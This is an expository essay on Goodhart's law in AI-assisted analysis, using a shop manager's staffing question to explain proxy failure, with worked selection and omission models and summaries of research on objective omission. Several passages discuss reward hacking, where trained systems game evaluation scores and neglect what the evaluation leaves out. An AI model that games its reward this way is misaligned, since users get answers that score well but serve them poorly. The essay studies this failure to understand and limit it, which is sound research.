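# When the user's question is a poor proxy for the aim: Goodhart's law in AI-assisted analysis

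## The question, the aim and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to lose its link with the goal once someone pursues the proxy itself. It began as a remark about central banking, and writers on education, health care and machine learning later took it up. It is also relevant when people at work ask an AI system a question and act on the answer, as many people now do. The question is an incomplete proxy for the person's aim, so a system that works hard to satisfy its wording can return an accurate answer that is of little use.

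Suppose a manager of a chain of shops has money to hire a few more people and wants to know which branch needs them. Sales seem like a way to find out, so she asks an AI system, "Which branch had the highest sales last quarter?" The system correctly answers that the city-centre branch did, with £2.1 million. But that branch is the largest in the chain, with thirty staff, and it may need no one. A suburban branch sold £900,000 with eight staff, or £112,500 per person against £70,000 in the city centre, and it may be losing customers because of long queues. These figures are illustrative, and sales per person would also be only a rough guide to where staff are needed.

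Her *aim* is what she wants the answer for, in this case a decision about staffing. The *stated question* is the wording she gives the system. A *literal answer*, such as "The city-centre branch", satisfies the wording without taking the aim into account. A *proxy* is something people measure or pursue in place of what they want, because the two usually go together. The stated question is a proxy for the aim. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for whatever scores best on the proxy, for example how many drafts it writes before it keeps one.

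Using a proxy can be reasonable. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives familiar examples, such as test scores for education and step counts for health, and points out that proxies let people decide when the true value is too complicated to measure. People use questions as proxies for their aims for much the same reason. The manager knows about rotas, queues, a branch head who is about to retire and a lease that runs out in spring, and she cannot type all of it.

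Nor would more careful typing close the gap. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* retells an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, hears that there is, cannot find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. No speaker can list every reading to rule out. People get by because a competent listener guesses from the situation what the other person is after, or asks.

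### From monetary targets to measures

The published papers from the Reserve Bank of Australia's July 1975 conference on monetary economics include "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" by Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. The Reserve Bank's bibliography of its own research (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1990) identifies this paper as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law. The paper is about monetary targeting, the attempt to steer prices and output by controlling the amount of money in the economy. The case for such targets rested on past data, in which money and spending had moved together fairly steadily. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

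One way this happens is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, according to an encyclopaedia cited by McIntyre (2000) on a Cambridge web page about the law. If the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, banks can offer another that does the same job for customers but falls outside the official count. The amount of money counted then no longer moves with spending.

Goodhart made little of the remark. He told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his more serious articles. In a 2007 lecture, *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, he noted that an obituary of Milton Friedman had credited Goodhart with undermining monetarism, "though without much justification". He spent most of that lecture arguing that central banks had gone too far in ignoring money and should keep watching it as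 a cross-check on their forecasts. So he did not think a proxy was worthless because it had failed as a target. Likewise, the question the manager typed is still good evidence of what she wants, and often the best there is.

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. As McIntyre records, she was following a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin. Her version is shorter and much broader, and Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that replacing "statistical regularity" with "measure" lost something. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure because it is what the owner wants to control. On Davies's reading, the law concerns proxies for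 the state of a complex system that nobody can observe directly, and the lesson is to target what you care about and not something related to it. That is sound advice for a central bank, which can target inflation itself, but the manager can follow it only in part, by writing down more of her aim.

People who work on AI alignment tend to use a third wording. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a proxy that stops being a good proxy once it "becomes the target of optimization pressure". This wording restores the idea of pressure from Goodhart's sentence, and I think it is the most useful of the three for AI-assisted analysis.

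When Goodhart's law is applied to questions, the relevant regularity is that answers that fit the wording usually help the person who asked. This mostly holds between colleagues.

The branch-sales answer, however, involves hardly any optimization pressure, since the system does only one look-up. The answer misses the aim because total sales, without headcount, were a weak guide to staffing from the start. Strictly, this is a poor question rather than an instance of Goodhart's law, which applies when the gap between the answer and the aim widens as the system searches harder.

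### Four ways for the link to give way

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Their examples concern wind gauges, school tests and dead cobras, but each mechanism can also occur when the proxy is a question.

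The regressional variant is the simplest. An imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who selects for high values of the proxy also selects for error. Suppose the manager asks for a two-page analysis of branch sales, and the system writes fifty drafts and keeps the one that best fits her wording. That draft fits best partly because it is useful and partly because it includes detail with no bearing on staffing. It is probably still more useful than an average draft, but less useful than its fit to the question suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. On its own, the effect mainly leaves the answer less useful than expected. More searching makes the answer worse only under further assumptions, which formal models spell out.

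Selection can also push a proxy into a range where its old link with the goal no longer holds, which is the extremal variant. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings become a poor guide to damage in the most severe storms. Suppose that higher sales do go with longer queues across the chain's ordinary branches. The branch with the highest sales may be a different kind of shop, one that fills a few bulk orders for builders and has almost no queue. By asking for the "highest", the manager directs the system to the place where the pattern she noticed among ordinary branches is least reliable.

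In the causal variant, acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal by changing or bypassing whatever connected them. A teacher who alters grades, for example, raises the measure without improving anyone's learning. The same can happen when the proxy is a question. Previously, when the manager wanted sales figures, an assistant would phone the branches and also hear that the suburban shop badly needed staff. The assistant's knowledge of the branches produced both the answer and the useful remark that came with it. An AI system that reads the figure from a table answers the question equally well, but it bypasses the phone calls that used to make such answers useful.

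The adversarial variant requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form of it with Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more people use an indicator for decisions, the more others will corrupt it. If branch heads learn that head office uses the sales question to decide on hiring, one of them may book April's orders in March to rank first.

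The adversarial variant fits this setting least well. Ordinarily, the user wants help, developers built the system to give it, and nobody gains from the wrong staffing decision. Manheim and Garrabrant define the category broadly enough to include an agent that merely pursues the metric it is rewarded for, and a trained AI system could count as one. But the damage in that case comes through the regressional and extremal routes already described, so the word "adversarial" adds little except a suggestion of bad faith. The popular picture of Goodhart's law, in which staff manipulate their figures, is therefore a misleading guide to what goes wrong when a system answers a user literally.

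### The question and the training score

Training introduces another proxy before the manager types anything. Developers train a system partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to raise the scores. The scores may come from people, a program that checks results, or a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. The score is a proxy for how well the system answers the question, just as the question is a proxy for the aim. Machine learning researchers use the term *reward hacking* for cases where maximising a simplified reward leads to behaviour that the developers did not want, and Neth describes it as related to Goodhart's law.

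Either the question or the training score can be a poor proxy while the other is a good one. If the score were perfect, the system would always give exactly what the wording called for, and the manager would still hear about the city-centre branch. The score can also fail when the question is good. Suppose she had explained her aim in full, with headcounts and waiting times attached, but the system had learned in training to write at length because raters scored long answers highly. She might then get eleven pages that rank every branch on every available figure without helping her decide on staffing.

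The two faults can also add up. A judge who sees only the stated question has no reason to mark down a literal answer, so training against such judges can make a system better at giving literal answers. The faults need separate repairs, because better checking of answers against questions will reduce reward hacking but won't help when the manager's question is a poor proxy for her aim. Nor will phrasing her question with great care protect her from a system that learned the wrong habits in training.

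### A test for the failure

An answer can fail a user in several other ways, most of them easier to detect. If the manager asks about the third quarter and gets figures for the second, the answer is false. Schneier on Security uses nearly this example to distinguish plain error from what the essay calls genie behaviour, in which a system fulfils a request in a way that no reasonable person would have meant. The essay also distinguishes genie behaviour from prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks the system into doing something it should not. A system can also invent sources, such as a sales report that does not exist, but anyone who looks for the report will find that out. Checking the figures and sources won't reveal the problem with a literal answer, because the figures are right and the sources are real.

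Flattery is somewhat closer to this problem. A system flatters when it shifts its answer towards what the user believes or would like to hear. For example, the manager might have written that the suburban branch was surely her best seller, and the system might have agreed despite the figures. You can check for flattery by changing the opinion in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. The literal answer about the city-centre branch would stay the same whatever she hoped for.

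The failure has occurred if the user, seeing the answer and knowing the facts, would truthfully say "that is what I asked but not what I needed". A manager who receives second-quarter figures when she asked about another quarter could not say this, because she did not get what she asked for. Nor could a manager who wants to give a prize to the top-selling branch, because the answer meets her need, even if she typed the same words and received the same reply as a manager whose need it didn't meet. The failure lies in the relation between an answer and an aim, so nobody can find it by inspecting the question and the answer alone. Statisticians have long called a related mistake, giving the right answer to the wrong problem, an error of the third kind.

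The "reasonable person" standard that Schneier on Security proposes for AI agents is similar, but it can lead to a different judgment. Under this standard, a system acts correctly if it does what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. A reasonable stranger who knew nothing about the hiring budget might well have named the city-centre branch too, so the system did nothing wrong by that standard. The user would still say she did not get what she needed. Her test identifies the failure but doesn't settle whether the manager should have prevented it by saying more or the system by asking.

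Hindsight can mislead here because people sometimes discover what they want only when they see an answer, and then blame it for missing an aim they did not yet have. The condition about knowing the facts causes more trouble in practice. A manager who never learns how long the suburban queues are will hire for the city centre and rate the answer highly, so neither her complaints nor her satisfaction scores will reveal the problem.

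## How optimising for the wording can make an answer worse

Two small models, both with illustrative numbers, help to show when searching harder widens the gap between an answer and the aim. In the selection model, a system chooses among finished drafts. More searching keeps helping the manager, but by less than the scores suggest. In the omission model, a system divides limited time between what she asked about and what she left out. Beyond a certain point, spending more of that time on her question leaves her worse off.

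### Choosing among many drafts

Suppose the system writes n drafts of the manager's analysis, scores each for how well it fits her question, and gives her the one with the highest score. Each draft also has a value for her staffing decision, which the system cannot measure. Assume fit and value each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about one draft in six scores above 1 on each. Assume also that fit and value have a correlation of 0.5, so drafts that fit the question better tend to be more useful, but not reliably.

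The fit of the winning draft depends on how many drafts the system writes. The best of n drafts has a fit below x only if all n do, and the chance of that is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draft falls below x. Differentiating gives the density of the best fit, nΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x), where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The expected best fit is therefore n∫xΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x)dx, a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). This integral has no exact solution for general n, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, but a computer can evaluate it easily. It is 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The approximation (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, agrees to within about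 0.01.

We can write a draft's value as V = 0.5F + 0.87E, where F is its fit and E is the part of its usefulness that fit does not predict. (The coefficient 0.87 is √0.75, which keeps the standard deviation of V at 1.) E averages zero and is independent of F. Because the system chooses by F alone, the winning draft's E still averages zero, so its expected value is half its expected fit.

| Drafts written | Expected fit of the chosen draft | Expected value of the chosen draft |
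|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

A manager who expected a draft's value to match its fit score would be disappointed, and more so as the system wrote more drafts. The shortfall grows from 0.77 with 10 drafts to 1.62 with 1,000. But the value grows just as much, so she should still prefer the best of 1,000 drafts to the best of 10. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and by itself it never makes the answer worse.

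Searching through more drafts is a poor use of effort. Going from 10 drafts to 100 adds 0.48 to the expected value, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.37. Fit also predicts value less well among the best-fitting drafts. In the top 1%, the correlation between fit and value is about 0.18, because these drafts differ little in fit but still differ a great deal in everything else. If the system showed the manager the five best-fitting of 100 drafts, and she could recognise the most useful, she could expect a value of about 2, which is more than she would get if the system chose from 1,000 drafts by fit alone.

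### Dividing limited time

The selection model assumes a fixed set of drafts, so it leaves out the work a system neglects in order to score well. In the omission model, the system divides twelve hours among three tasks: ranking the branches by sales (a hours), checking whether the branches are comparable in staff and size (b hours), and checking whether sales are rising or falling (c hours). The value of the analysis to the manager is √a + √b + √c. The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first hour spent on comparability reveals that the city-centre branch has thirty staff, but by the ninth hour there is little left to find. The manager asked only for the ranking, so the score for answering her question is √a.

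Suppose the system first spends one hour on the ranking and three on each of the other tasks, leaving five hours unused. It then optimises harder for the question.

| Hours (a, b, c) | Question score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 (five unused) | 1.00 | 4.46 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 2.45 | 5.91 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

At first the system uses idle hours, so the ranking improves without harming the other tasks. Once all twelve hours are in use, any further hour on the ranking must come from another task. At (6, 3, 3), moving one hour from comparability to the ranking adds 0.20 to the ranking's value and removes 0.32 from the comparability check's value. The exchange then gets steadily worse. The twelfth hour of ranking adds only 0.15, and if it replaces the only hour spent on comparability, it removes 1 from the comparability check's value.

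Most of the damage comes from moving the last two hours to the ranking. If the system takes hours equally from the other two tasks, the analysis is still worth 5.16 when the ranking has ten hours, and it falls below its starting value only when the ranking has about 11.4. Moving the last two hours raises the question score by 0.30 but lowers the true value by 1.70. The best division, four hours for each task, gives a value of 6, so a moderately literal system does almost as well as possible.

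In the selection model, the system's search uses up nothing the manager needs, but in the omission model, time spent on the ranking leaves less for the two checks. The limited resource could also be pages in a report or the manager's attention as she reads it.

### The general result and its limits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of the omission model. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, and a cost function that also rises with every attribute determines which states of the world are reachable. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine increases the value of its objective in small steps and eventually gets as far as the resources allow. The shop analysis is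 a case with three attributes, and the question mentions one of them.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly without lowering its score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective does mention. That would raise its score, so the machine could not yet have reached the best state by that score. This is why the process in the shop example ends at (12, 0, 0).

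Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching the floor is not necessarily a disaster. Their main theorem gives two conditions that together imply that optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. One is a mathematical property called compactness, which here means, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unreachable or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, with costs that keep rising, are typically enough for this. The other condition is that some unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

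The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimises only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

The first theorem applies to the shop analysis, but the unlimited harm of the second does not, because the amount of comparability checking cannot fall below zero. The value therefore never falls below 3.46. Many answers probably have a similar lower limit, which restricts the loss to what the answer left out. An AI agent that also acted on the answer, for example by sending dismissal notices, could do much more damage.

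Economists have long known a version of this problem among employees. If a job has several tasks and the employer can measure only one, rewarding that task draws effort away from the others. Holmström and Milgrom analysed such contracts in 1991. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI and derives that any optimised agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover. It also argues that the problem grows as agents gain more tools, because the aspects of quality multiply in combination much faster than anyone can add checks. But too little effort on one aspect does not always cause harm overall. At (6, 3, 3), the system already puts too little effort into comparability, and the manager is still better off than she was at the start.

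#### When omission leaves the user worse off

Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when proxies fail. It is too weak because it can hold when nothing goes wrong. For example, someone might value happiness x and beauty y equally, with neither able to fall below zero and with resources that limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. Pursuing happiness alone leads to about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain for someone who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, even though compactness holds in both cases. Similarly, if the system in the shop analysis had begun with one hour on each task, worth 3, then spending all twelve hours on the ranking would have been an improvement.

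Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Neth argues that a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The shop analysis supports this, since value there cannot drop below zero and optimisation still did harm.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in the best reachable states, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best outcome, although it may improve on the starting point. Actual Balance, which is stricter, requires that some unmentioned feature is above its floor today, and that every reachable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave the person worse off than doing nothing.

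The shop analysis meets Minimal Balance, since the best division gives four hours to each task. It does not quite meet Actual Balance, because an analysis with no comparability check but six hours on each of the other tasks is worth 4.90, more than the starting 4.46. The manager could drop either check and still end up above the starting value, but dropping both would leave the analysis below it. So Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it.

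The distinction also helps her decide how much effort to put into her question. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the gap between the best outcome and the outcome from maximising the proxy, here 6 − 3.46 = 2.54. If describing her staffing problem completely would take effort she values at less than 2.54 in the same units, she should do that rather than let the system maximise the ranking. The loss relative to the starting point is only 1.

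Two other remedies take less work than a complete description. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising the proxy is harmless if the machine leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the shop analysis, this means stopping at (6, 3, 3). Alternatively, the person can revise the objective as the work proceeds. At the start, an extra hour is most useful on the ranking, so the manager's question is a good one. Two hours later, each task has had three hours, and the ranking no longer deserves priority. If she then asked about comparability and trend too, the remaining three hours could bring the analysis to (4, 4, 4).

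The proof that revision works applies only if the machine does not waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. Neth's more basic objection is that the person must know which features matter most at each moment to revise the objective correctly, and people use proxies precisely because they cannot easily find that out. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things start to get worse, but the manager would have to notice the decline, and she may never learn what the missing checks would have shown.

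### Rare, large errors

A question can also fail under heavy optimisation even when it leaves nothing out. The score may be right about almost every possible answer, but a system that searches long enough will still find the exception. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which allow four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1, so a perfect optimiser that follows the proxy will choose the crash.

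Cross and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many states and none is perfect, a proxy's mistake about a single state can be enough to cause the worst outcome. If people regard several states as perfect, the proxy can be wrong more often before this becomes possible. The theorem covers what could happen within a given error rate, not how often a real training process or question produces such a mistake.

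A small change to the selection model shows how the amount of searching matters. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 has a misplaced decimal point that turns the city-centre branch's sales from £2.1 million into £21 million. The system's score favours drafts that identify a clear winner, so a draft with this error always outscores drafts without it. The table gives the expected value of the chosen draft if a draft with the error is only as useful as an average one (a value of 0), and if it badly misleads the manager (a value of −3).

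| Drafts written | Chance that at least one has the error | Expected value, error makes the draft average | Expected value, error misleads badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.60 | −1.30 |

The error hardly matters with 10 drafts, but with 1,000 the system will more often than not find a faulty draft and choose it. The value therefore rises and then falls as the number of drafts grows, as in the omission model. Here it falls because the system searches long enough to find a faulty draft that it wrongly rates as excellent, even though it neglects nothing.

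As one remedy, Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If the system wrote 1,000 drafts and picked at random from the fifty that fit best, it would choose a faulty draft only about 2% of the time. The expected value would be about 1.0 in the milder case and 0.95 in the worse one. This method sacrifices some quality to protect against the system's own scoring mistakes.

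#### The shape of the error

Real errors vary in size, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked which distributions of error make optimisation harmful. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Optimisation means keeping only the options with the highest M, and more optimisation means keeping a smaller fraction of the options. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation becomes useless for the goal, and *strong* when it becomes harmful.

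Whether optimising for the wording makes an answer worse depends mainly on how quickly large errors in the score become rare. In a normal distribution, they become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme. A very high score would then usually come from either an exceptional draft or an exceptional error, and the quality of the chosen answer would depend heavily on which is more common.

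El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection on the measure gets stricter, as in the original selection model. However, the correlation between the goal and the measure among the top-scoring options slowly fades towards zero. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal rises to a plateau, which is the weak version of Goodhart's law. If the errors instead follow a power law, which makes very large errors far more common, the goal first rises and then falls back to the average of options chosen at random. When the goal can also take extreme values, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the errors have the heavier tail. If the goal's tail is heavy enough, the measure stays reliable because the highest scores come from exceptionally good options.

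When errors in the score follow a power law, a higher score among the top scorers can indicate a worse draft, rather than merely being uninformative. A poor draft needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high score. Under a power law, an error that has to exceed some size will on average exceed it by an amount proportional to that size, so poor drafts that reach a high score tend to exceed it by more.

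Optimising a measure can backfire even when it correlates strongly with the goal. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. In the selection model, by contrast, the best of 1,000 drafts was an improvement with a correlation of only 0.5. In a simulation of a recommender system whose users grow attached to what they have seen, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 settings. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling evidence, which seems right for such a simple model.

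Most of these results assume that the size of an error is unrelated to the value of the option. Under that assumption, extreme optimisation can at worst make the choice effectively random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the largest errors occur on the worst options, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit. The last column of the table above gives a mild example, in which the drafts with the inflated score are also the most misleading.

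In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the law benign when, at high values of the measure, the goal keeps rising even though it is no longer correlated with the measure. They prove that this happens for normal distributions even when goal and error are related. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, but the algebra needs only a positive correlation between goal and measure, which the selection model has. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values of the goal. In that case the goal falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter, so a heavier tail does not always make the result worse.

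### From the theorems to actual questions

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply the tail results to general-purpose AI. They argue that human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write down in full, so the gap between a training objective and what developers want can grow in the many directions the objective leaves unconstrained. They regard strong Goodhart as a plausible default under continued optimisation. They also argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because doing so would require a formal statement of the goal, which developers cannot give. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, and they link the lack of one to a loss of control over AI systems.

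The argument about the breaking point is persuasive, and it applies to the manager too. She cannot calculate how many drafts are too many without knowing how useful each one is. The claim about the default is weaker. If nobody can observe the tail of the discrepancy, nobody has observed that it is heavy, and a large number of unconstrained directions does not show that it is. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Many scores also have a maximum, such as ten out of ten. A large discrepancy can then arise only if a well-scoring answer is very bad for the user, so it is more useful to ask how much harm a ten-out-of-ten answer could do. The harm is modest for a question about shop staffing but may be large for one about medication.

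The theorems also describe what happens as optimisation increases without limit, but a system answering a question usually does only a limited amount. If it looks up one figure or writes three drafts, it may stop long before further optimisation would make the answer worse.

The models therefore predict that optimisation makes an answer worse only in fairly specific circumstances. Either the question must leave out something that competes with the requested work for a limited resource, or the score must contain rare, large errors that favour bad answers. In both cases, the system must also search past the point where more effort helps. Otherwise, the user can expect a disappointing answer, but not one that gets worse with effort.

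When someone types a single search term or asks a chatbot one question about a symptom, there is little optimisation for the wording, so most of the loss should come from the initial mismatch between the question and the user's aim. A research agent that must fit its reading and writing into a fixed budget may neglect features the user cares about but didn't name, and its reports should improve if the user names them or allows more room. When a system runs many analyses and reports the most favourable, rare errors become the main concern, and reporting several of the results will help more than naming more features. Training can optimise for a proxy much more strongly than any single request, so it is the setting where answers are most likely to improve at first and then get worse.

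To detect that pattern, a researcher has to measure the value of answers at several levels of effort, because Goodhart's law and a bad question would explain a single poor answer equally well.

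## How much of an aim people can state: consultants, librarians and lists of objectives

In the omission model, the manager's question mentioned one of the three things that mattered to her, but that share was an assumption. Statistical consultants and reference librarians have long complained that people's questions leave out something essential, and a series of experiments has measured how many of their own objectives people write down without help. None of this work involves an AI system, so it indicates how much of the gap between question and aim exists before a system does anything.

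### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statistics students learn about two kinds of error in hypothesis testing: rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) described a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Other statisticians have used "error of the third kind" for other mistakes, but Kimball's definition is the relevant one here.

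In one of his examples, an engineer wanted to estimate the size distribution of some particles. He showed a busy statistician nineteen numbers, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that his method could not detect anything smaller. He asked how to estimate the mean and variance, assuming a normal distribution. The statistician gave him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which covers that problem.

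But the engineer had let a suspension settle and worked out, at various times, what percentage of the particles was larger than a certain diameter. The nineteen numbers were those diameters, not measurements of nineteen particles, and they depended only on when he took his readings. The real data were the percentages, which called for a different method. When one of his calculations fell far outside a table in the reprint, he went back to the statistician, who only then realised the mistake.

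The engineer had stated his aim fairly well but left out a fact about his data, so Kimball's error covers missing facts as well as missing aims. Kimball blamed both researchers and statisticians. Researchers may say too little because they doubt that the statistician will follow the subject, because their ideas are still unformed, or because they don't want to take up time, and statisticians fail to keep asking. He also pointed out that only corrected errors become known, so nobody can say how common uncorrected ones are.

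In 1974, Mitroff and Featheringham extended the idea to choosing the wrong representation of a problem. By their definition, the manager erred before she typed anything, when she turned a staffing problem into a ranking by sales.

The person answering can also distort the problem. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* argues that many statisticians replace the researcher's question with one that is mathematically easier. The statistics magazine *Significance* repeats a remark attributed to the statistician George Box, who called the step from the real problem to a solvable one the "big approximation" and any shortcut in solving it the "small approximation". In those terms, Kimball's complaint was that universities prepared students only for the small approximation. One modern safeguard against the big approximation is to fix the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate,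 before choosing a method.

### From a need to a request

Librarians have studied how a question changes before anyone else hears it. Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), drew on long interviews with specialist librarians and distinguished four levels of need. The manager's staffing problem could pass through all of them:

- The *visceral need* is the actual need, which may be only a vague dissatisfaction. The manager feels that some of her shops are struggling.
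- The *conscious need* is a rambling description in the person's head. She thinks of queues, complaints and a small hiring budget.
- The *formalized need* is a clear statement of the question, such as "Where would extra staff help most?"
- The *compromised need* is the question as the person puts it to the system, recast to suit what the system can deliver. She knows that the company keeps sales figures, so she asks which branch had the highest sales.

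A librarian usually hears the last of these and tries to work back to the clear statement, or even the rambling one, before planning a search. Taylor says the librarian finds out five things along the way: the subject, why the person wants the information, who the person is, how the request relates to the way the library organises its files, and what kind of answer the person will accept.

Taylor thought the reason for a request was probably the most important thing to find out, because people who cannot define what they want can often say why they need it. In his interviews, a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* led to work on a company proposal about commercial aviation. Someone who wanted to check whether a certain place existed needed information on rat repellents.

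One librarian told him that writing a question down "doesn't help one bit", because a written question gives no feedback. The same is true of typed prompts, unless the system replies with a question.

Taylor's evidence consists mostly of librarians' recollections, and he chose librarians whose clients brought demanding questions. He noted that there were no quantitative data on these conversations. His levels describe how a question can come to differ from the need behind it, but they don't measure how large the difference usually is.

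An AI system accepts ordinary sentences, so people have less reason to recast their questions to suit it. But the information scientist Nicholas Belkin argued in 1980 that recasting is only part of the problem. Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025), in *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, quote his view that "even given complete freedom of language", a question usually only approximates what would resolve the need. Belkin separated the difficulty of understanding a need from the difficulty of putting it into words, and in 1982 he returned to the problem with Oddy and Brooks. People consult a system because they lack some knowledge, and that lack can prevent them from specifying what would help. A manager who has never considered that the branches differ in size will not ask for headcounts, even if she can word her question any way she likes.

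### Counting what people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can list their objectives for a decision in their own words. They use "objective" to mean anything a person hopes to achieve by deciding.

Participants first wrote down all the objectives relevant to them. They then read a master list of about thirty objectives and ticked every relevant one. Finally, they matched their own entries to the items they had ticked. A broad entry such as "career" could match several items. A ticked item without a match was an objective that the person recognised but had not listed.

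In the first two studies, MBA students imagined choosing an MBA programme again. In the second, participants ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The students in the third study were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think, received a reminder partway through, and could consult other people.

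| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | MBA programme | MBA programme | Summer internship |
| Participants analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Average number ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, listed without help | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Of these, only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share omitted | 56% | 54% | 53% |

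According to the paper's abstract, participants omitted "nearly half" of their relevant objectives, but in every study they omitted slightly more than half on average.

Participants in the third study rated the objectives they had omitted almost as important as the ones they had listed. They scored the importance of each relevant objective from 1 to 9, and the listed ones averaged 7.4 and the omitted ones 6.8. For comparison, the researchers added an objective that only five people had ticked, which averaged 4.7, and one that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, which averaged 2.9.

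Bond and colleagues describe the omitted objectives as almost as important as the listed ones. The ratings support this better than the rankings do. In the second study, omitted objectives had an average rank of 5.8 within the top ten, against 5.1 for listed ones, where 1 is the most important. But this comparison excludes about half of the omitted objectives, because they did not make the top ten. In the first study, omitted objectives made up 56% of all relevant objectives, about 40% of the top ten and only 28% of the top five.

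So people tend to list what matters most to them, but not reliably. In the first study, 71% of participants missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 10% missed the most important one. In the second, the figures were 79% and 35%.

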